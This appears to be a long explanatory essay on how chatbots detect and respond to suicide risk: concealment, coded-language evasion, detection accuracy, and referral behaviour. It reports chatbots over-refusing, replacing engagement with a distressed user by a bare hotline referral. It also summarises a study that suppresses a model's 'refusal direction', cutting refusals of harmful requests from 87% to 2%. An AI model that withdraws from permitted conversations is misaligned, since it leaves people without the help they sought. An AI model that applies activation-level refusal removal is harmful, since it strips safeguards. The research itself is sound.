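Some people who deny suicidal thoughts are in serious danger. Richards and colleagues, in *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, searched the records of a health system in Washington State for patients who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a depression questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. They found 42 such patients and interviewed 26.

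Many said they had answered truthfully and hadn't been having suicidal thoughts at the time. Ten had been drinking when they attempted suicide, and several described an unplanned attempt after heavy drinking. Concealment can't explain these cases, and a promise of confidentiality wouldn't have prevented them. Others did hide their thoughts. One man feared that somebody would "handcuff me and send off a whole bunch of sirens" and didn't know whether the therapist would call his wife. Some were embarrassed, or wanted their clinicians to feel that the treatment was working.

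Richards and colleagues show that some people who hide suicidal thoughts are at risk, which is all the fourth premise requires. They don't show that such people are common, because they interviewed only patients who had attempted suicide and so left out those who hid their thoughts and never made an attempt.

Broader surveys conflict on whether people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts are at higher or lower risk than those who do. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts hadn't told anyone. They had fewer social contacts than those who had told someone, but were less likely to have frequent suicidal thoughts or severe distress. In a study of adolescents cited in *Characterizing Silence*, nondisclosure was at least as common among those who had attempted suicide (27%) as among those with suicidal thoughts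 (22%).

If the adult survey is right, the simple formula overstates the loss, since it counts everyone who falls silent as equally at risk. In the example, 95 people stopped disclosing. If they were half as likely as the others to attempt suicide, their silence would hide about as many attempts as that of 48 typical at-risk users. But the survey compared people who had already told someone with people who hadn't. The people who would stop talking because of a new trigger could differ from both groups.

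### When states changed their laws

When laws take effect at different times in different states, researchers can test this more directly by observing what happens after a trigger appears. The best-known example began in 1976, when the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist could warn the victim, notify the authorities or hospitalize the patient, according to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*. Many other states adopted similar duties.

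Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. The paper used a fixed-effects model, which compares the change in homicide in states that adopted such a law with the change over the same period in states that didn't. This controls for lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana having more homicides than Vermont, and for changes that affected all states equally. Edwards suggests that some dangerous patients avoided treatment that would have prevented violence.

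If the estimate is right, a trigger meant to save lives led to more deaths. But the estimate is doubtful, because the method can't separate the laws' effect from that of other changes that affected only some states at about the time they passed their laws. Many states also passed them in years when homicide was rising and falling sharply for other reasons. Edwards reports that the result held up in other versions of the model and in tests designed to expose false effects, which makes it more credible but doesn't rule out these other explanations.

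The effect also seems very large for its cause. Suppose people who might tell a therapist about a threat commit one in ten homicides. For total homicides to rise by 5%, homicides by these people would have to rise by 50%. This is possible only if treatment had been preventing a lot of violence or the laws scared a large share of dangerous patients away from treatment.

The estimate also changed before publication. Behar's 2010 blog post, *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, reproduces the abstract of an early draft, and the 9% in its headline is almost twice the published figure. A change this large suggests that the result depends heavily on how Edwards built the model.

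Even a correct estimate wouldn't show that patients concealed anything, because Edwards measured homicides, not what patients said. The early abstract suggests that the laws may instead have given therapists a reason to avoid the most dangerous patients. Those patients could be left without a therapist even if they had concealed nothing. An operator that shut out users who mention suicide could cause the same harm without any user choosing to stay silent.

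### The HIV evidence

Research on HIV reporting suggests that deterrence can be much smaller than people predict. In CDC's nine-state survey, interviewers asked people how likely they would be to get tested in the next year if anonymous tests weren't available. Without any reporting to the government, 72% said they were likely to, compared with 61% if results were reported by name. That relative fall of about 15% would almost cancel out an improvement in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.95.

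California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS* summarizes a CDC study of publicly funded testing in six states that introduced reporting by name. The total number of tests rose in four of the six states the following year, and CDC's researchers described the policy's effect as small.

The totals may hide declines in some groups, though. Testing fell among gay men in Louisiana and Tennessee and among people who injected drugs in Louisiana, Michigan and New Jersey. Suppose a state carries out 10,000 tests a year, 1,000 of them for gay men. If their tests fall by 20% and everyone else's rise by 5%, the total rises by 250 even though gay men get 200 fewer tests. An operator that looked only at the total number of mental health conversations on its service could miss a similar decline in one group of users.

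The survey also found more concern among gay men. Of those who had never been tested, 35% in states with reporting by name cited this concern as a reason for not testing, compared with 11% in other states. But few called it their main reason (3% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance). Fear of learning that they had HIV was far more common. A reporting rule can therefore worry many people but change the decisions of only a few.

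Reporting by name didn't obviously help, either. People whose names went to the health department notified an average of four partners, the same as people who tested anonymously (UCSF, 1999). If a trigger does little good, even a small loss of disclosure may outweigh its benefit.

The HIV findings may not apply to suicide. Eight of the nine states in the survey still offered anonymous testing, so people who feared the register could get tested without giving their names. People also had to take a test to find out whether they had HIV, whereas suicidal people already know about their thoughts and can say nothing. These differences suggest that a trigger for suicidal thoughts could deter more people than HIV reporting did.

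### Fear of a mistake and fear of being stopped

People can hide suicidal thoughts because they expect a false alarm to send them to a hospital they don't need, or because they intend to die and expect a correct alarm to get them stopped. Speaking of Suicide (2025) mentions both the widespread fear of police and hospitals and that some people "just don't want to be stopped."

*I just held it to myself* reports interviews with women who had suicidal thoughts during pregnancy or after giving birth. One woman played down her thoughts of self-harm because she knew she wouldn't kill herself and worried that a clinician would have her committed anyway. By her own account, an alarm about her would have been false. Another woman told her therapist that she had suicidal thoughts but didn't reveal how close she was to acting on them, so an alarm would have been correct in her case.

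A more accurate detector could reassure the woman who feared a mistake, if she knew about it and believed it was more accurate. It would not reassure someone who fears a correct alarm, and it might make that person more guarded because it would be more likely to detect what they disclosed.

Better accuracy can win back people's trust, but the number who start disclosing again would overstate how many suicides it prevents. Most people who fear a false alarm believe they aren't in danger, so those who return will tend to be at lower risk than those who stay away. Winning them back is still worthwhile, because they gain from talking and some of them will be wrong about their own risk or get worse later.

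Some people want help and agree that they are in danger, but fear that the help on offer would make things worse. One patient whom Richards and colleagues interviewed said that clinicians kept suggesting a mental hospital, although it had been a bad environment for her. A detector that was right every time wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still lead to the same hospital.

Exaggerated fears may be easier to change. Therapists interviewed for *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, who work with military clients, tell them early on that suicidal thoughts alone don't necessarily lead to hospitalization, and promise no surprises. This fits what Blanchard and Farber's clients wanted. The therapists believe this helps, but the interviews didn't measure whether their clients disclosed more.

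### Telling a chatbot instead

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people disclose less to a chatbot when they know it can alert someone. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* used a fairly similar method. It randomly assigned American adults to imagine having either a general mental health concern or suicidal thoughts and asked how they felt about seeking help from AI or from a human professional. But it did not vary what would happen after they disclosed the problem.

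HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a national survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these, 63% hadn't told anyone about using them. They may still have told a friend or parent about the problem itself, so the figure doesn't show that they confided only in a chatbot.

If at-risk people also tell other people what they tell a chatbot, deterring them from telling the chatbot does less harm, because someone else will probably find out. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety how likely they would be to seek help for suicidal thoughts from various sources. They said they were less likely to turn to chatbots than to friends and family or to professionals. Their intention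 to use chatbots wasn't correlated with their intention to seek help from either of these groups, but it was correlated with their intention to use anonymous online sources. People with more severe anxiety were also more inclined to use chatbots.

These results count against the idea that suicidal people generally prefer chatbots to humans. They also suggest that someone's willingness to confide in a chatbot is a poor predictor of whether they would confide in a doctor, so some users could be disclosing only to a chatbot. After accounting for general willingness to seek help, people more inclined to use chatbots were less inclined to turn to friends but more inclined to turn to a partner. But 58 people are too few to rule out a modest correlation, and the study measured intentions, which had overstated deterrence in the HIV research. It also included no questions about monitoring.

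Whether losing these disclosures does harm depends on how much the conversations help when no trigger fires. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which 3% of adult students who used an AI companion said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. The same review warns that young people may feel a sympathetic chatbot is enough and put off telling anyone who could do more. If that happens often, a chatbot's ordinary support could do more harm than good, and users who stopped confiding in it might be better off, but only if they then told a person.

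Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes this happened to her daughter. MPR News reports that Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, in the fall of 2024. She had a therapist, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. She died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to instruct it to act as a therapist called Harry.

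Laura Reiley's daughter had told Harry, a ChatGPT persona, about her suicidal thoughts. According to Reiley, her daughter's therapist didn't know she was suicidal, and her parents and best friend didn't know how deep her distress was. ChatGPT advised her to get professional help, make a safety plan and contact 988. It's unclear whether she contacted the line. Reiley thinks that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have shown in her relationships with people, and that she "might be alive today."

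Reiley may be right, but one case isn't enough to establish it. Nobody can know whether Rottenberg would have told her therapist if ChatGPT hadn't existed. We also know about her conversations because she died. Journalists don't get to read the chat logs of people who confided in a chatbot, felt better and later told a friend, so we can't learn much from the known cases about how often a chatbot replaces human help and how often it leads people to it.

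The case also does not show that a trigger kept Rottenberg silent. Reiley and Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, both emphasize shame. The reporting does not establish that Rottenberg feared hospitalization, and she might have told just as little to a therapist who had no power to hospitalize anyone.

People often take Rottenberg's case as a reason for chatbots to alert someone. An alert might have saved her, since the people around her were ready to help and didn't know how bad things were. But if she had known that Harry could contact her parents, she might have held back from Harry too. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature didn't exist yet. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert at Johns Hopkins, points out that a user can avoid it by opening another account. OpenAI told NPR that the feature has had "good adoption" but shared no figures.

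Whiteside also noticed that ChatGPT never asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Newer chatbots seldom ask such questions either. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help. All the chatbots recommended such help at the start, but of the 8,818 later replies that urged the user to seek it, only 2% asked what was stopping them. A user who avoids therapists because of an exaggerated fear of hospitalization would rarely be asked about that fear, and unless the user raised it, the chatbot would have no reason to correct it.

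## Evasion: when people change their words

Some people who fear a trigger evade it by changing their words rather than going silent about suicide or self-harm. For example, a girl might tell her friends about cutting herself using a nickname that they all know but the software doesn't recognize. In the formula for the share of at-risk people a trigger reaches, evasion lowers sensitivity but not the share who disclose, whereas concealment lowers the share who disclose.

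Evasion therefore does less harm than silence, as long as somebody who understands the message can respond to it. Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbot users change their words to avoid detection. Most of the evidence comes from social media, where companies have restricted certain words for more than a decade.

### Instagram's restricted tags

In February 2012, a widely read article exposed blogs that promoted eating disorders. By May, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced plans to limit such posts. Instagram banned some of the hashtags that people used to find these posts and put a warning on others.

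Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarizes a study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues of what users did next. The researchers started with nine tags that Instagram hadn't banned, found others that often appeared alongside them, and removed any that were ambiguous or about recovery. They used the remaining 72 tags to collect 6.5 million public posts from January 2011 to November 2014, excluding posts with recovery tags. Among the most popular tags, they found 17 that Instagram had restricted and 672 altered versions of those 17, or about 40 for each.

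Posts with altered tags got more engagement from other users. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider eating-disorder community. This severity finding doesn't establish the claim, in the full headline of the Georgia Tech article, that banning words "makes it worse." People with the most disturbing posts had the most reason to disguise them, so the ban may have affected who used altered tags without making anyone more ill.

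A comparison with Twitter, which had no such ban, gives better evidence that the ban caused the new spellings. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) compared 2.4 million of the Instagram posts with 4,043 Twitter posts. Altered tags appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of the Twitter posts. After the ban, that share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but didn't change significantly on Twitter.

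The 51.9% overstates deliberate evasion, because the researchers counted some ordinary forms, such as a plural, as altered tags. Most posts with an altered tag had one that differed from the original by a single letter. At most about 22% of the Instagram posts had a tag that differed by two to four letters. These more heavily altered tags became much more common over time, but they hardly appeared on Twitter.

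A rule about tags also misses untagged posts. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, found that people in these communities could find untagged posts and had other signals for recognizing one another, and that the platforms' recommendation systems kept circulating the content. This problem matters less for chatbots, because their detectors can read the whole message.

### The feedback loop

Suppose 200 out of 100,000 messages express suicidal thoughts, and 160 of these contain a certain word. Another 640 messages contain the same word in a news story, a lyric or a joke. An operator flags every message with the word. (All the numbers are invented.)

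Half of the 160 people then learn about the rule and replace the word. People who write about the news have no reason to change theirs, so the rule now catches half as many true cases but raises as many false alarms as before. The operator notices the substitute and adds it to the rule. The wider rule catches 60 of the 80 people who had switched, but it also flags 1,200 harmless messages because the substitute is an everyday word. Later, half of the people the wider rule catches switch again.

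| Stage | True alarms | False alarms | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule flags the original word | 160 | 640 | 80% | 20% |
| Half of those caught replace it | 80 | 640 | 40% | 11% |
| The operator adds the substitute | 140 | 1,840 | 70% | 7% |
| Half of those caught switch again | 70 | 1,840 | 35% | 4% |

Evasion lowers both sensitivity and PPV, whereas moving a threshold usually raises one and lowers the other. An operator can regain some sensitivity by widening the rule, but only until people change their words again. The older words will keep causing false alarms unless the operator removes them.

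Two assumptions matter a lot here. The first is that the substitute has ordinary uses. Adding an invented spelling to the rule would cause few false alarms because it has few other uses, but adding a common word or a celebrity's name could cause thousands. The second is that people in danger are more likely to switch than everyone else. If half of the 640 harmless messages also changed their wording, PPV in the second row would stay at 20%, but sensitivity would still fall to 40%. If only those harmless messages changed, PPV would rise to 33%.

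### Who changes their words?

The Instagram posts suggest that people with more severe problems are more likely to switch words, but research on TikTok suggests that many people with nothing harmful to hide do it too. For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the summer of 2022 about "algospeak," which means deliberately shortening, misspelling or replacing words in social media posts. Many made videos about subjects such as sex education, gay and transgender life, and recovery from sexual assault, and said they used substitutes because TikTok had removed or hidden videos that broke no rule.

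One creator who made educational videos about sexual assault said that TikTok took down a video for harassment because it contained the word "harassment". Videos with the word disguised stayed up. If this account is right, a false alarm led directly to evasion.

The creators could only guess how TikTok's software worked, though. One who spoke openly about abortion rights was surprised that others felt they needed coded language. As with concealment, people may change their behavior because of a rule that doesn't exist. The researchers found the creators by searching for substitute words, so the interviews can't show how common the practice is.

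Twelve of the 19 thought TikTok's software gradually learned to recognize the substitutes, which would force users to find new ones. The researchers also saw some evidence of this. Three of the 70 terms they searched for returned no videos, only a reminder of TikTok's rules or a crisis line number.

### Penalty or habit?

People can use a substitute to avoid a penalty or because everyone around them uses it. Stewart and colleagues found that newcomers who had posted under the eating-disorder tags for less than ten weeks used the most heavily altered tags. The longer people stayed, the more they went back to standard spellings. If they only wanted to get around the restrictions, they would have had the same reason to disguise their tags a year later. Newcomers may have been trying to show that they belonged. Posts with more heavily altered tags also got slightly more likes, but not more comments.

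Stewart and colleagues offer two other explanations. A newcomer might want to claim a tag of their own. Or some "newcomers" could be people banned by Instagram who returned with new accounts and used stranger spellings to avoid a second ban. The data track accounts rather than people, so they don't show whether a new account belongs to a nervous beginner or to someone returning after a ban.

If people disguise their words to avoid a penalty, a milder response from the operator should lead fewer of them to do it. In comments to Georgia Tech, Chancellor suggested that Instagram leave the tags searchable and show people who select them links to organizations that offer help. People who disguise their words out of habit would probably keep doing so whatever the operator did.

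A substitute word is also poor evidence that someone is hiding anything, because they may be using it out of habit. A teenager who always uses a slang term for suicide with her friends may use it with a chatbot without knowing that a detector exists. The mental health professionals who advised on *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) pointed to slang and abbreviations that young people in Singapore use for suicide, self-harm scars and overdoses. A detector should recognize such terms, but it would be wrong to treat a teenager who uses them as more deceptive, or more determined to die, than one who writes "suicide".

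### What support communities lose

People recovering from an eating disorder need many of the same words as people who promote one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) lists ten TikTok hashtags that it classes as attempts to get around moderation. Across all ten, at least 53% of uses came with the plain tag for recovery. For *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), GPT-4 summarized the descriptions of videos under altered tags, and the summaries were mostly about recovery, awareness and mutual support.

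Neither result proves that the videos were harmless. Some people may add a recovery tag as cover, and a video's description can be more wholesome than the video. Several of the ten tags are misspellings of "recovery", so a few could be typos. But it seems clear that a rule against the altered tags would affect many people who are trying to get better.

These people lose something even if the platform never removes their posts. Someone who has just left treatment and searches for the ordinary name of her illness may find only a notice, because the people who could encourage her use a spelling she has never seen. Counts of deleted posts, like those from Germany's NetzDG, don't measure this loss because they leave out posts that people reworded before posting.

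Blocking a tag also affects people who use it in an ordinary way. TikTok blocked one tag that is also a common name for women and sent people who searched for it to mental health resources.

Some users probably lose more than others. The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, who calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship," told Yates of the University of Illinois that TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects users who are already marginalized. *Conformity of Mental Illness through Content Moderation* (2020) argues that moderation treats some experiences of an eating disorder as normal and marginalizes others. For example, a woman may have no trouble posting about a successful recovery but lose her audience, perhaps when she most needs it, if she relapses and describes it honestly.

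The same posts can also harm other users. A frank description of a relapse may comfort one reader but suggest harmful behavior to another, so a platform can have good reason to limit who sees it. That reason is much weaker in a private conversation with a chatbot, where nobody else reads the user's words.

### Can language models end the cycle?

The loop in the example depends on a list of words. A language model uses the whole message, so it might infer what an unfamiliar word means, much as a person would, and distinguish a joke from a threat. If a model could dismiss 90% of the 1,840 false alarms in the third row of the table without dismissing any true ones, PPV would rise from 7% to 43%. On this view, evasion is a problem with old software, and better software will solve it.

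Models handle coded language much better than older methods, but they still make many mistakes. For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts on any subject from TikTok and Bluesky, and two annotators judged whether each contained coded language. Just under 45% did. Older classifiers, trained on some coded terms and tested on others, were right about 68% of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 were right 83% to 84% of the time when their instructions described 11 general ways to disguise meaning, such as respelling, abbreviation and symbols.

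Without these descriptions, GPT-5.4 was right about 79% of the time. The published figures imply that the descriptions raised its sensitivity from about 60% to 77% and lowered its specificity from about 93% to 90%. The model missed fewer coded posts but wrongly flagged more ordinary ones, the same trade-off as lowering a threshold. Firoozfar and colleagues think this could suit a first screening but warn against using it to remove posts automatically.

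The models did worse on 800 Chinese reviews. With the same descriptions, accuracy was 81% for Sonnet, 70% for GPT-5.4 and 63% for DeepSeek. The reviews came from *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026), a study of how Chinese speakers hide complaints in Google Maps reviews that look neutral or positive. In the title's example, the Chinese for "not tasty," said quickly, sounds like the words for "newspaper" and "eat."

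Wan and colleagues also found that coded language can be rare. It appeared in only 19 of the 5,391 restaurant reviews they read, or 0.35%. They then searched for more examples and collected 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded. In this collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, and 67% of its flags were correct, which means it wrongly flagged about 6% of the uncoded reviews. If this false positive rate were the same among ordinary reviews, where 0.35% are coded, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. The true share may be higher, because the search brought in many uncoded reviews that resemble coded ones and are easier to mistake for them.

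These studies measure only whether a model detects coded text. A suicide trigger must also determine whether the writer is in danger, which the disguise doesn't reveal. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that eight models did poorly on 1,308 test cases in which suicidal thoughts were only implied. Those models are now old, but the newer chatbots in Mock and colleagues' tests also failed to recognize indirect signs of suicide risk in about half the scenarios. The Verily filter did very well on its own test messages, but only 8.6% of the crisis messages used slang or masked language. Nelson and colleagues recommend updating such test sets as slang changes.

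Newer models will probably make fewer of these errors. But a single test can't show whether the cycle has ended, because the people who wrote these posts were trying to get past older software or human readers. A fair test would use a language model to run a trigger, let users find out what it flags, and measure its sensitivity again some months later. No published study seems to have done this.

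Evasion should be harder in a chatbot than on TikTok, because a user who wants a useful answer has to write something the chatbot understands, and an operator can use that understanding to detect danger. A disguised TikTok post only has to make sense to other people, so it can succeed even if no software understands it. Someone who only wants to vent to a chatbot, however, may not care whether it understands.

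Unlike a social network's filter, a chatbot can also ask what an unclear phrase means. To test how often models do this, Tan and colleagues built 10,003 prompts with indirect expressions of distress, many from Singaporean forums, and had five models, including GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, reply to 2,001 of them. The researchers used six practitioners' labels on 30 sample prompts to build an automated profile of what each practitioner would want in a reply. The models provided sympathy at least 90% of the time when a profile called for it, but asked a clarifying question only 60% to 83% of the time when a profile called for one.

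These scores are rough because 30 examples are few to learn a practitioner's judgment from. The practitioners also disagreed a lot. On average, two practitioners agreed on only about half of the labels that either of them chose. GPT 5.6 Terra's replies fully satisfied one peer supporter's profile 91% of the time and another's only 65%. Still, the gap between sympathy and questions matters for detection. A chatbot can reply kindly to a message about being tired of everything without finding out whether the user means work or life, and the user's next message may be no clearer unless the chatbot asks.

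## Over-refusal: when the chatbot withdraws instead of helping

When a chatbot recognizes that a user may be suicidal, it may refuse to engage or give a referral instead of an answer. For example, if a man writes that he has thought about killing himself every night since his divorce, the chatbot might say it can't discuss this, or it might give him a hotline number and suggest a therapist without mentioning the divorce.

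A chatbot can also add a crisis notice to a reply that doesn't need one. For example, a woman might ask how to sleep better before a job interview and get good advice, followed by the number of a suicide hotline. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle mental health topics, marks down replies that assume a crisis when there isn't one.

The woman still gets her answer, so she loses very little, but the man loses the conversation. The laws in New York and California require a referral, which an operator can show beside a full reply, and they don't require the chatbot to end the conversation.

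The difference matters more because most alarms are false. At the base rate OpenAI estimates, if an operator replaced the answer every time a filter like Verily's fired, about five in six people who lost their answer would have shown no sign of suicidal planning or intent.

### Disclosures and requests

A person who tells a chatbot that he wants to die uses many of the same words as a person who asks it for a way to do it. Withholding instructions that could kill someone protects him, but refusing to talk about how he feels does not, and he may have told nobody else.

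A message can express distress and also ask for harmful instructions. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk and Refusal* that a chatbot should then withhold the instructions but still respond to the distress. Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that an abrupt refusal is itself harmful. They think a scripted hotline message can feel like rejection and leave a distressed person more isolated, which could raise the risk of physical harm. These effects are plausible, but Ni and Yang didn't measure them.

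### Which models refuse?

Goel and colleagues tested eight language models on three sets of social media posts. They used 1,504 posts from SuicideWatch, 1,500 posts from a self-harm dataset and 243 posts from X that annotators had labeled as self-harm. Each model replied to each post under four conditions:

- with only a general instruction to be kind and helpful
- with labels describing the post, such as "loneliness" or "self-harm"
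- with a protocol for responding that clinicians had helped to write
- with both the labels and the protocol.

An AI judge, GPT-5-nano, then classified each reply as a refusal or not. It counted explicit refusals, referrals given instead of an answer, and sympathy general enough to fit almost any post. A second GPT-5-nano judge checked each reply for 29 problems, such as overlooking signs of suicide risk or giving wrong information about sources of help. A reply with at least one problem counted as risky. The table gives the results for the SuicideWatch posts, in percent.

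| Model | Refused, no help | Risky, no help | Refused, labels | Risky, labels | Refused, protocol | Risky, protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 | 49.3 | 18.6 | 59.4 | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 55.5 | 1.2 | 71.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3 | 39.4 | 1.2 | 56.7 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5 | 26.5 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9 | 51.7 | 0.2 | 64.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
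| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7 | 63.9 | 0.5 | 62.6 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 48.8 | 0.2 | 49.9 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4 | 17.8 | 0.6 | 18.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Without labels or the protocol, five of the eight models refused less than 3% of the time on all three sets of posts. Phi-4-mini refused between 21% and 28% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 10% and 19%.

Refusals also explain only a small part of the risky replies. Even if all of Llama's refusals counted as risky, at least 43% of its replies engaged with the post and were still risky. The most common problem was inattention, mostly missing signs of danger or distress.

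The labels made half the models perform worse. They cut Llama's refusals from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On the posts from X, Gemma's replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Across the two sets where this happened, the errors included irrelevant sources of help and inappropriate recommendations to escalate. An operator whose detector passes its flags to the chatbot is doing something fairly similar, so a correct flag could easily lead to a worse reply unless the chatbot is also told what to do with it.

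### Suppressing refusal inside the model

Goel and colleagues also looked for the cause of the refusals inside the models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it passes through a series of layers. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the model began its reply, for 255 harmful requests and 255 harmless ones. None of the harmful requests mentioned suicide or self-harm. They then subtracted one average from the other:

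refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The further a message's numbers lie along this direction, the more the model's internal state resembles its state when it receives a harmful request. The direction also predicted refusals of suicidal posts. If we pick one post that Llama explicitly refused and one that it answered, the refused post lies further along the direction about 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the set of posts. For Phi-4-mini, the figure is 73% to 90%.

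One experiment tested whether the direction causes refusals by removing it from the models' internal activations at every layer. Llama's refusals of ordinary harmful requests fell from 87% to 2%, and Phi-4-mini's from 95% to 12%. Removing a random direction instead changed almost nothing.

They then tried this on all the posts each model had refused, plus an equal number it had answered. The SuicideWatch results are again in percent.

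| | Phi-4-mini, normal | Phi-4-mini, suppressed | Llama-3.1-8B, normal | Llama-3.1-8B, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in any way | 35.3 | 18.6 | 34.0 | 0.3 |
| Named the risk of suicide or self-harm | 49.8 | 38.4 | 73.7 | 52.6 |
| Risky | 44.7 | 71.4 | 48.2 | 71.9 |

With refusal suppressed, the models engaged more often, but they named the danger less often and gave more risky replies. The share of risky replies rose in five of the six combinations of model and post set, and stayed the same in the other. An operator couldn't safely remove the refusal direction, because the model also relies on it to refuse harmful requests.

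The results also show that refusals depend partly on chance. Half of the posts in this test were ones the model had refused earlier, but when it replied to the whole set again under normal conditions, it refused only about a third. For Phi-4-mini, this means at least 95 of the 323 posts it had refused got a different kind of reply the second time. A user could reasonably find such a refusal arbitrary.

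### The clinicians' protocol

The protocol did much better. On its own, it significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and it reduced refusals in the models that refused most. The protocol has three levels of concern. At the standard level, the chatbot helps with what the person asked and doesn't bring up suicide unless the post calls for it. At the elevated level, it responds to the person's feelings, asks directly about their safety, mentions the 988 hotline and may suggest a simple coping step.

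At the crisis level, the reply must stay under about 150 words. The chatbot expresses concern, acknowledges the distress in one or two sentences, gives the numbers for emergency services and 988, and encourages the person to contact someone they trust. It ends by asking whether they are safe and can reach one of these sources of help. It gives no advice and doesn't try to solve the problem.

Reducing refusals seems to explain little of the improvement. When the researchers put back the part of the refusal direction that the guidance had removed from Phi-4-mini, its refusals on SuicideWatch rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but its risky replies rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%. The guidance must also have improved the replies the model gave when it did engage.

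However, the crisis reply is close to a referral that replaces an answer. The protocol describes it as "a brief safety bridge to real human help, not counselling." The judge could count even a sentence or two about the man's divorce as engagement. A short reply with prescribed contents also leaves less room for any of the 29 mistakes, several of which the protocol directly addresses. The protocol clearly improves scores on this checklist, but the study can't show whether a suicidal person would find the reply helpful or stay to read it.

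An AI judge made all of these ratings, and most of the models are small and can be downloaded by anyone. Gemini-3.8-Flash is probably closest to what people were using in 2026. Without the labels or the protocol, it refused at most 1.2% of the posts in any of the three sets, so outright refusal may be a minor problem in current chatbots, at least when the disclosure comes in a single message.

### What happens after the user says no

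Many people in a crisis turn down help, so a first referral often doesn't work. In an audit of 2,550 scripted conversations, Nepal and colleagues tested what chatbots do next. The simulated user opened with anything from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to die that day, declined outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

All 17 chatbots started nearly the same way. The first reply contained a referral in 99.7% of conversations and almost always named a specific service. The chatbots then differed greatly in persistence, which Nepal and colleagues measured as the number of times the user could decline before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help. The average was 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

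| Chatbot | Kept referring through all ten refusals | Asked about safety | Asked what stood in the way | Offered to keep talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 94.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The first column shows the share of conversations, and the others show shares of the replies after the user first declined. Gemini repeated its recommendation almost every time and did little else. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped recommending outside help immediately but kept asking whether the user was safe. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help and asking about safety. All four rarely asked why the user didn't want help, which fits the overall figure of 2%.

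Under the notification duties in New York and California, these four chatbots would count the same, because each provided a referral at the start. A chatbot can therefore meet a referral duty whether it handles the next ten messages well or badly, and the number of referral notices would not show which had happened.

Nepal and colleagues think it is hard to justify a chatbot that stops recommending outside help after the user refuses once, but they don't claim to know how persistent it should be. A user who hears the same recommendation ten times may leave. A chatbot that stops can also raise the recommendation again later, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in 76% of conversations after the user changed the subject. Its score of 0.01 therefore makes it seem to have given up more completely than it did.

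The less persistent chatbots were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80), which could make it easier for someone to put off telling a person. Chatbots persisted only a little longer when the danger was greater, for an average of 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 after a stated intention to die. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of the same chatbot, the newer one persisted less, and the researchers can't explain why.

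The simulated user never softened, explained himself or changed his mind, as a real person might. The researchers also used the models without the extra instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps.

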